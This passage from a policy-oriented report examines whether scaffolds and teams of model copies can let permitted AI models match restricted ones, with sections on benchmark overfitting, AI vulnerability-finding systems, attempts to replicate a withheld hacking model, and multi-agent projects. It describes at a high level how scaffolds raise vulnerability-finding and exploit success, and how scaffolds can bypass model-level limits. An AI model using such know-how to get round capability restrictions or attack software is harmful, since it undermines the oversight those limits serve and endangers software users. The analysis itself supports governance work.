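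Ding and colleagues count this as overfitting, which is fair if the aim is a more capable agent. It is also a clear case of a scaffold containing abilities that the model lacks. Opus 4.8 wrote its knowledge of the simulation into ordinary code, and the 0.8-billion-parameter model contributed nothing. A rule based only on the model inside such a system would miss the scaffold's abilities. But the method needs a small world with predictable tasks, and nobody has shown that it works for open-ended research.

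SWE-bench gives the best evidence of real improvement. Across the five combinations with significant gains there, the remainder G averaged about 90%. One scaffold, for example, caught commands that the model had written in a form the system could not read. But two of the four scaffolds that Meta-Harness produced for this benchmark did worse than the originals on held-out repairs, although the method had found no overfitting or extra inference in either. Their gains on the 48-task search set were four and six tasks (8.3 and 12.5 points). When a program picks the best of many candidates on so few tasks, part of the best candidate's measured gain is due to chance.

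Choosing scaffolds carefully helps only a little. When Ding and colleagues also chose them by their scores on a separate validation set, the held-out result improved in 10 of 16 cases and worsened in the other six.

### More frequent success or new abilities

Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer, then compared each model on its improved scaffold with a stronger system on the original scaffold. On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges that fit a case, they compared GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, they compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B. On AppWorld, they compared GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort with the same model at high effort. Ranges in the table cover scaffolds from two separate searches.

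| Test | Weaker system, original scaffold | Weaker system, improved scaffold | Stronger system, original scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench, pass@64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| Hard HotpotQA questions, pass@128 | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| Hard AppWorld tasks, pass@128 | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

On LawBench, the smaller model leads by 16 points with one attempt, loses its lead at 11 attempts, and trails by 4 points with 64. Most of the improvement from the new scaffold is elicitation, since 21 of the 25 points it added at pass@1 came from cases that the model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts with the old scaffold.

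On the hard HotpotQA and AppWorld tasks, no selected scaffold beat the stronger system at any number of attempts. Kim and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA search with more hard questions in the search set. Success on a single attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but the share of hard questions solved within 128 attempts did not change. If the set had 41 questions, which would fit the percentages, the larger model solved only two more within 128 attempts.

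Expansion does happen when the scaffold controls what information the model can reach. This experiment included the *Blow Out* question, which the model solved in 122 of 128 runs once the scaffold fetched the right page. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B with an improved scaffold solved 89.0% of all HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B with the original scaffold solved 85.3%. A scaffold can therefore help a small model outperform a much larger one even when both get many attempts. Results on the hard subsets suggest that this is less likely when the reasoning is the hard part.

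The classification scaffold also transferred badly to three new datasets, where its solve rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than the plain scaffold's. One of its prompts allowed several answers, which suits classifying criminal charges, but the scaffold used the same prompt for a bank's customer queries, which each have exactly one correct label.

### Cheap models on routine work

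Transfer matters less to a business that wants an agent for one repetitive job. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models on seven such jobs, including auditing attendance records and checking budget requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scaffolds and was also the frontier model used for comparison.

The improved scaffolds raised scores significantly in 16 of 21 model-job pairs. The average score of the best small model, Gemma 4 26B, rose from 31.4% to 80.2%. That was about 89% of Gemini's score, at 4% of its cost per task. On budget requests, Gemma scored 98.3%, slightly above Gemini. Its scaffold gave it a fixed plan and fewer tools, and stopped it from sending the same message twice. Each search cost $20, which the savings covered after 13 runs on average.

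The gains were largest where every instance of a job followed the same steps. When Yang and colleagues made two of the jobs more varied, the average score with improved scaffolds fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. In repetitive work, a strong model can solve the difficult part once and write the solution into the scaffold for a cheap model to follow. A dangerous capability could be packaged the same way if it amounted to a stable procedure, but this would be much harder if it required a new approach each time.

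### Commercial scaffolds against general ones

Searches that start from a weak scaffold can show large gains that would never appear in a good product. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, tests whether those two heavily engineered products outperform the general scaffolds it normally uses. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

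METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, the simple loop described earlier. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has one copy of the model give advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Neither model showed a statistically significant difference in performance between its two scaffolds. When METR resampled its data to test how stable the comparison was, Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5%.

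This is good evidence that the engineering behind the two products had not made these models much more capable on long unsupervised tasks. Codex has a simpler structure than Triframe, so the comparison is not quite between complex and simple scaffolds. METR also notes that people mostly use the commercial products interactively, and that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when no user was present. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed the result. The models date from 2025, and later ones might behave differently.

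Lee and colleagues list published TerminalBench-2 scores for Opus 4.6 that range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in the highest-scoring scaffold, although they could not reproduce the top score from that scaffold's public code. Several teams tune their scaffolds to this benchmark, whereas nobody had tuned Claude Code or Codex to METR's tasks. Much of the spread may therefore come from the kind of tuning that Ding and colleagues classify as overfitting.

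### Whether better models need scaffolds less

Earlier evidence on this was mixed, and newer experiments help explain why. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tested seven models and found that those of middling ability gained most from improved scaffolds. Strong models such as Claude Opus 4.6 were already close to their highest possible score. Weak models had the most room to improve but often failed to use what the scaffold offered. Qwen3-32B loaded the new material in only 25% of cases, compared with about 96% for strong models.

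Much of the other evidence fits this hump shape. Among the small models that Yang and colleagues tested, the more capable ones gained more, from about 16 points for the weakest to 49 for the best, which puts them on the rising side. Kim and colleagues found a falling side on LawBench, where a better scaffold raised pass@1 by 25 points for GPT-OSS-20B but 11 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate within 64 attempts fell by one point.

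The choice of comparison can also determine whether scaffolds appear to matter less for larger models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five scaffolds on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The leading scaffold's advantage over one competitor shrank as the models grew, but the gap between the best and worst scaffolds showed no clear trend.

Stronger models seem to be better at writing scaffolds, which is a separate skill from using them. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which scores models on how well they improve another agent's scaffold, found that newer releases generally did better. Yang and colleagues got worse scaffolds from a cheaper proposer, even though the savings paid for more rounds. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the stronger model of each family gained more from rewriting its own scaffold, while GPT-5.6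 Luna's changes lowered its own score by 9 points. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, however, found that the ability to write useful updates hardly varied with a model's general capability. Stronger models probably do have an advantage, since three of the four results show one, but the tasks differed and the question is not settled.

Strong models can also pass some of this advantage to weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), various models built scaffolds to help GPT-5.4 mini on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. Every scaffold improved the small model's performance, and many raised it above that of the full GPT-5.4 without a scaffold.

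On balance, scaffolds stop helping on any given task as models improve, because the models can manage it unaided. The gains then reappear on harder tasks. This can happen quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 averaged 59.3 in VISTA, a scaffold built for the benchmark's games, while VISTA's developers report a perfect score with Opus 5.0, although possibly under different limits.

If a treaty stopped training, no new models would arrive to make old scaffolds unnecessary. The main concern would be how much scaffolds could still improve the best permitted model on dangerous tasks that it currently fails. Permitted models could also use scaffolds written by stronger models. A scaffold is a file of readable code, so it would keep working after a government withdrew the model that wrote it.

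## Vulnerability-finding systems as a test of crossing a red line

Computer security offers the best public evidence on how far a scaffold can raise a dangerous capability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is an input or program that uses it. Machines can check both. If an input makes a program corrupt its own memory, a monitoring tool reports the error, and if an exploit works, the attacker gains unauthorized access. Repeated attempts are useful because these checks reliably identify the ones that succeed.

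In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. No law or treaty required this, but the decision marks something close to a red line. It raises the concrete question of whether someone could have matched Mythos Preview by putting better software around a model that was publicly available that month.

### Google's Big Sleep

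Big Sleep is an agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. It grew out of Project Naptime, a 2024 framework. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* explains that Naptime was meant to imitate how a human security researcher works. Goemans and colleagues describe Big Sleep as a language model with tools such as a code browser for following a function through a large program and a debugger for pausing the program and inspecting its state. They credit it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Google's *A summer of security* dates Big Sleep's first real-world find to November 2024.

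Big Sleep finds and reproduces each flaw without help, and a human expert checks the result before Google reports it, a spokesperson said in Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025). Its best-known find began with a lead from Google's threat analysts, who had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw in the database software SQLite but could not identify it, Techzine reported. Big Sleep then identified the flaw, and Google Cloud believes this was the first time an AI agent directly foiled such an attack.

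Google has since built larger systems. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a scaffold for Chrome that can switch between proprietary and open-weight models, uses a record of every past Chrome vulnerability, has a separate critic agent, and scans the code repeatedly because results vary between runs. Two recent Chrome releases fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, although that total includes bugs that outsiders reported. Another Google tool, CodeMender, calls a cheaper model many times and merges the results into one report. It found 55 confirmed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to ThaiCERT. A chain of agents at Google's Mandiant unit found over 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*.

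These accounts show that models in scaffolds find serious flaws in heavily tested software, but not how much the scaffolds contributed. The models improved over the same period, and none of the accounts compares a system with the same model working without its tools.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on calls to commercial models.

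Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the systems' code and the contest's records. Most systems ran two searches side by side. One used a fuzzer, a program that runs the software on huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes, and a language model supplied promising starting inputs. In the other, a language model read the code, picked out suspicious places and tried to write inputs that would trigger a fault, often with access to a debugger. The two searches shared their results, including near misses. To repair a flaw, a model wrote a patch, then the system rebuilt the program, replayed the input that had triggered the fault and usually ran the project's own tests.

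Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, averaging 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real, unplanted flaws. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more while competing for bonus prizes, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

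The published cost of $152 per task is an average over every successful submission. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. The total works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 different planted flaws, but this overstates the cost for a single team because seven teams were searching for the same flaws.

To see what the systems added to older methods, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a fuzzer with no language model. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and together they found 22 different ones. For 15 of those 22, the system was given a recent change to the code, which greatly narrowed down where the flaw could be.

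That experiment measures what language models add to a fuzzer. The experiment on repairs is more useful for the question about scaffolds. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two simple agents, Claude Code and a minimal patching loop, the inputs that triggered each flaw. At least one of the agents repaired 36 flaws, and neither could repair another 27. The contest systems repaired 16 of those 27 but failed on 9 of the 36. The elaborate scaffolds thus made new repairs possible but missed some easy ones, mostly because of engineering failures such as full disks and crashed schedulers. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only the simple techniques would have finished in the top three.

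Automatic checks also worked much better for finding flaws than for repairing them. Experts reviewed patches that had passed every automatic test and judged 38% to 46% of the simple agents' patches to be wrong, compared with 16% to 21% for the top two teams. Many of the simple agents' wrong patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause. The difference between finding and repairing favours attackers, who don't need to repair anything.

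### Claude Mythos Preview

The scaffold in which Anthropic tested Mythos Preview is far simpler than any finalist's. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes starting Claude Code on an isolated machine with a program's source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and many copies then ran in parallel, each focusing on a different file. A final copy filtered out unimportant reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old.

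Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview for hacking, and its comparisons with earlier models suggest that the improvement came from the weights. The publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

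In another of their tests, the gap widened as the task got harder. They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6, which caused roughly 250. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets, while Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and went no higher.

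The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found a clear improvement. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while other models never did.

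Epoch AI was much less sure of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage here is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

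Axios reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos in hacking ability (*OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). GPT-5.5 was a newly trained model, so its performance doesn't show what a scaffold could have done for an older one.

### Attempts to match it with permitted models

Within days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, argued that the software around a model matters more than the model. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested small and open-weight models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and his follow-up, *System Over Model*, put such models in a simple scanner. Two other security companies, Semgrep and Vidoc Security, published their own tests in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) and *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* respectively. A researcher who writes as clearbluejar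 reran Fort's scanner with open-weight models in *System Over Model, Tested*.

The table shows the results of these tests on two of the flaws, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD that lets an outsider take over a file server and the subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

| Test | Where the models had to look | Software around the model | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with background | None | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
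| Semgrep | The whole file | None described | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Main finding in 1 of 40 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file | Agent that splits the file into pieces | Found in 6 of 6 runs | Found in 3 of 6 runs |
| Fort, scanner | The whole file | Fixed stages of scanning and review | Found in 13 of 18 runs | No result given |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | Fort's scanner | Missed in the first run of both models | Not tested |

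In Fort's first test, a person had already found the relevant function in a huge codebase. The models received only that function and were told that some of its data came from the network. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the controversy, lists well-known commentators who cited the result as evidence against Anthropic's claims. But the result shows only that small models can recognise a flaw once someone has found the right place, and even then they were unreliable. After a critic suggested showing the models the repaired function, Fort found that only one of six consistently recognised it as safe, while three reported a vulnerability every time.

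Semgrep's result shows how much the location matters. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, although it usually identified the function after an initial wrong answer. Given only the function, both models succeeded in all eight runs. The whole-file test only partly follows Anthropic's method, although Semgrep presents it as doing so. Mythos Preview could run the program, test its guesses and try again many times, whereas Semgrep describes only a simple prompt, so its test removed most of the scaffold along with the hint about location.

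Vidoc Security restored part of the scaffold. It told the model which file to examine, but the model then divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece and could look up code elsewhere. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, after missing it in all eight runs of Semgrep's whole-file test. The prompts and scoring also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is the best evidence here that a scaffold can help a model find a flaw it would otherwise miss, without further training. GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time even with Vidoc's scaffold, and neither model fully reproduced the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

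Fort's first test, Semgrep and Vidoc Security gave the models the right file or function to read. Only Fort's later work and clearbluejar's included wider searches. Fort ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, over all 35,000 or so files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. Fort then examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, which is a real achievement for a cheap model. A maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. The models cost less than $100 for all of Fort's scans and tests. The kernel-wide result did not include the known flaw, which Fort had tested for separately on the file that contained it. A critic in the discussion of *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* objected that Fort's follow-up recovered the simpler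 FreeBSD flaw and not the OpenBSD one.

clearbluejar's experiment isolates the scaffold best, because the weights stayed the same while one stage changed. On about 50 files, the scanner with Google's Gemma 4 31B kept 30 findings, of which one was a real defect, and missed the known flaw. A new stage asked the same model to check whether an attacker could actually reach each suspected fault. It cut the 30 findings to 5. When clearbluejar fed it the known flaw separately, it kept the flaw in all five trials.

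In the same experiment, Gemma initially missed the flaw but found it every time when clearbluejar rescanned the faulty file 17 times. A single run can therefore mislead by making a miss look like a limit of the model.

None of these testers built a working exploit. Fort asked several models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and some gave plausible answers, but none thought of the step that made Mythos Preview's attack possible. Fort did not test the models' ideas and says the tests do not show open models carrying out the whole process. Vidoc Security did not attempt an exploit either.

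### What a fair test needs

A fair test would hold the targets, budget and basic tools fixed and vary only the model and the scaffold. Let V(M, H) be the number of targets on which model M succeeds in scaffold H. Call the permitted model P, the restricted model R, a basic agent loop H₀ and the best scaffold that anyone can build H₁. The permitted model crosses the line if

V(P, H₁) ≥ V(R, H₀).

The right-hand side uses the basic loop because Mythos Preview was already dangerous enough in a simple scaffold to restrict. The difference V(P, H₁) − V(P, H₀) measures how much the scaffold adds. Running R in H₁ would show whether the restricted model still outperforms P when both have the better scaffold. That matters to defenders but doesn't determine whether P has crossed the red line.

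The test should use whole programs with unpublished flaws, and the scaffold's builders should finish their work before they see the programs. Otherwise the scaffold may contain the answers, as some benchmark scaffolds do. The test should also include repaired versions, so that a system gains nothing by reporting flaws indiscriminately. Evaluators should score finding flaws and exploiting them separately.

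The budget should be measured in money, because a cheap model's main advantage is that it can make more attempts for the same amount. It should also include the cost of the hours people spend reading false alarms. Larger budgets raise success rates by themselves, so the test should cover several budget sizes. Each system also needs enough runs to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

No published test comes close to this. None of the five attempts ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions, and most named the file or function in advance. AISLE's claim to match Anthropic "three to three" on newly discovered FreeBSD vulnerabilities compares totals from searches that may have had very different budgets. Anthropic's own experiments compare models in a simple scaffold, so they measure V(R, H₀) and V(P, H₀) but not V(P, H₁), the term that matters most.

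On this evidence, nobody has shown that a scaffold took a permitted model across the line that Mythos Preview represents. That line was never very clear for finding vulnerabilities. In the second half of 2025, AISLE's system had used a mix of models to find 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. A good scaffold around a public model might well match Mythos Preview at finding many kinds of flaws, though probably with more false alarms.

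Models differ greatly in their ability to write exploits, and nobody has properly tested whether a scaffold could close the gap. Suppose Opus 4.6's two successes on Firefox came from 400 attempts, a rate of 0.5%. If that rate applied equally to every flaw, 500 attempts at one flaw would produce at least one working exploit about 92% of the time, and a program could identify it. If Opus 4.6 could exploit only one or two easy flaws, more attempts at the others would fail. The totals are consistent with both cases.

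Outsiders could not have settled the matter, because in May 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. When a developer or regulator restricts a model, it could record the model's score on a secret set of targets. Testers could later compare that score with those of permitted models in new scaffolds, without running the restricted model again.

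## Teams of many copies of one model

Many systems that search for vulnerabilities run several copies of a model at once. When Anthropic looked for flaws in OpenBSD, for example, each copy of Mythos Preview started with a different file. All the copies share one set of weights, so a limit on training applies equally to one copy and to a thousand. Whether a thousand copies can do something that one cannot depends on how they work together and on how much time and memory the single copy gets.

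### What extra copies contribute

Extra copies can help in four ways. The simplest is more attempts, whose effect the pass@k formula describes.

Copies can also each take a different part of the task. This mainly saves time, since one copy could do the parts one after another if the scaffold kept its results.

In mutual checking, one copy examines another's work. The checker starts with an empty context window, so it doesn't inherit the reasoning that led to a mistake.

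A team can do more work than fits in one context window. Each copy works within its own window and passes its results to the next through shared files.

A single copy could imitate all of this by working in sequence, with good notes and a new prompt for each role, so in principle a team has no ability that one copy in a good scaffold lacks, given enough time. In practice, the team's speed can be decisive, because a project that takes one copy seven months might take a team two weeks.

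The largest gains come from combining these mechanisms. Suppose a project has 500 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single error ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Now suppose a reliable checker catches each error and the scaffold allows three independent tries per step. The chance that all three fail is one in a million, so the project succeeds about 99.95% of the time. The larger system can reliably finish a project that the model alone would almost always fail, even though the model could already do every step. If the model can never do one of the steps, and nobody can break that step into easier ones, a team of any size will fail.

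### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

In February 2026, for example, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who describes the experiment in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, wanted the compiler to be able to compile Linux. The agents started from scratch and had no internet access.

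No agent was in charge. The scaffold coordinated them with a simple procedure:

1. Each agent gets its own isolated workspace and its own copy of the code.
2. It claims a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control software (git) makes the second one choose another.
3. The agent does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
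4. The scaffold starts a new session in a fresh workspace. The new session knows about earlier work only from the code and the notes stored with it.

Agents usually picked the next most obvious problem. Carlini gave a few of them standing roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. One copy working at the same pace would have needed about seven months. The agents produced 140 million tokens, and even a context window of a million tokens would hold less than 1% of that. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code, builds a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally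 impressed.

Dividing the labour was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is effectively one giant test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, so different agents could work on different bugs. The solution required a human idea and an existing program that already did the job correctly, and most new problems have no such program.

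The compiler still had faults, and new features kept breaking old ones. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of building a program, were buggy, and the programs it produced were slower than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. It also needed GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and concluded that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities".

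Carlini didn't give a single copy the same budget, so we can't tell from the experiment how much using a team helped. The result also depended on the new model. The previous one, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

### A research team with a lead agent

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a more hierarchical team that Anthropic had already built for Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the work and creates several subagents. Each subagent searches in its own context window and returns a summary, and the lead agent combines the summaries or orders more searches. The lead agent also saves its plan to a file, because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.

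On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by splitting up the list of companies, while the single agent failed after a slow search through one company at a time.

Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens". Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from extra inference, although separate context windows allow the team to use that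 many tokens productively.

Early versions were wasteful, and some created 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic warned that teams work poorly on tasks where the agents all need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and it said this included most coding. Eight months later, the compiler project showed that good tests and version control can partly overcome this difficulty.

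### Teams and single agents on similar budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of using more compute. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member got fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

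They tested four kinds of team. Independent agents never communicate, and the system joins their answers. In a coordinated team, one agent assigns and reviews the work. In a debate, agents exchange messages directly. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct messages. The scores below are averages across models, and a few of the lowest are approximate.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team reported |
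|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (coordinator) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (coordinator) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

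Across all the experiments, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because the work splits naturally. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. The small differences on command-line tasks and software repair mean little, because each setup attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide. Debate slightly improved on a single agent's score of 62.9% on office tasks, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks even though the single agent scored well below 45%. The statistical model behind the estimate explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on held-back data. It is better at choosing a design, and picked the best one in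 87% of held-back cases.

The researchers also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. They estimated these figures from token records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

Testing at equal budgets is right for an engineer who wants the most from a fixed sum, but it is less informative about red lines, because someone trying to cross one can spend more, and a team is a convenient way to do that. The teams in this study also had at most four agents, all running models from 2025. The study is good evidence that adding agents doesn't automatically help, but it doesn't show how much a large, well-funded team could do.

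### Why extra copies stop helping

Adding checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If each of five checkers independently misses an error 30% of the time, all five miss it only 0.2% of the time. But if 10% of errors fall in a blind spot that all the checkers share, at least 10% of errors get through no matter how many checkers the team adds. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory manuscript that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a scaffold in which one agent proposes possible errors and another tests each proposal, then found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model probably share even more blind spots than those three different models. The example also suggests that changing how the checkers work can help more than adding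 checkers or using a newer model.

Checking can also fail for mundane technical reasons. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that sent a false proof to three verifiers. Two correctly rejected it. The third never reviewed it because of a technical error, but the system recorded the error as another rejection, so the stored result looked unanimous. The same fault could have counted against a correct proof.

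Coordination also takes more work as a team grows. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to exchange information, and 16 agents form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of different sizes built web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and rose beyond that, while total token use kept growing.

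Steps that have to happen in order limit what a team can gain. If a fraction s of the work is sequential, n copies can finish the whole job at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times faster than one. When a fifth of the work is sequential, 16 copies are at most 4 times faster, and no number of copies can be more than 5 times faster. The Minecraft tasks show that a team can even do harm. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up part of a fixed budget.

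### Research mathematics and the December 2026 results

Mathematics suits teams better, because a problem can often be approached in several ways and agents can check and reuse small results. Liu lists several cases in which a team succeeded where a similar model had failed alone. GPT-5.5 Pro failed to solve a problem in combinatorics, but a team running GPT-5.5 solved it in about five days by building a shared store of verified facts. In another case, GPT-6 Astra could not find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry even with an expert's guidance, but a team of agents using the same model found one in 20 hours without help. Liu helped build these systems and chose the examples, so the cases show that a team can go further than a single model, but not how often it will.

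Google DeepMind's *AI co-mathematician* runs several lines of work in parallel, keeps records of failed proofs and requires reviews before it accepts a result. It scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems (*AI Co-Mathematician*), while the model inside it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% by itself (Tandemly, *The model scored 19%. The system scored 48%*, 2026). Google (2026) says that teams running a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, worked for hours or days at a time and solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science.

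In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a much bigger result. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in many of the larger number systems called quadratic fields. For each field, a finite object called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. For imaginary quadratic fields, they predicted that the average number of class group elements whose fifth power is the identity is exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the matching statement for third powers in 1971, but for fifth powers they could not even show that the average was finite.

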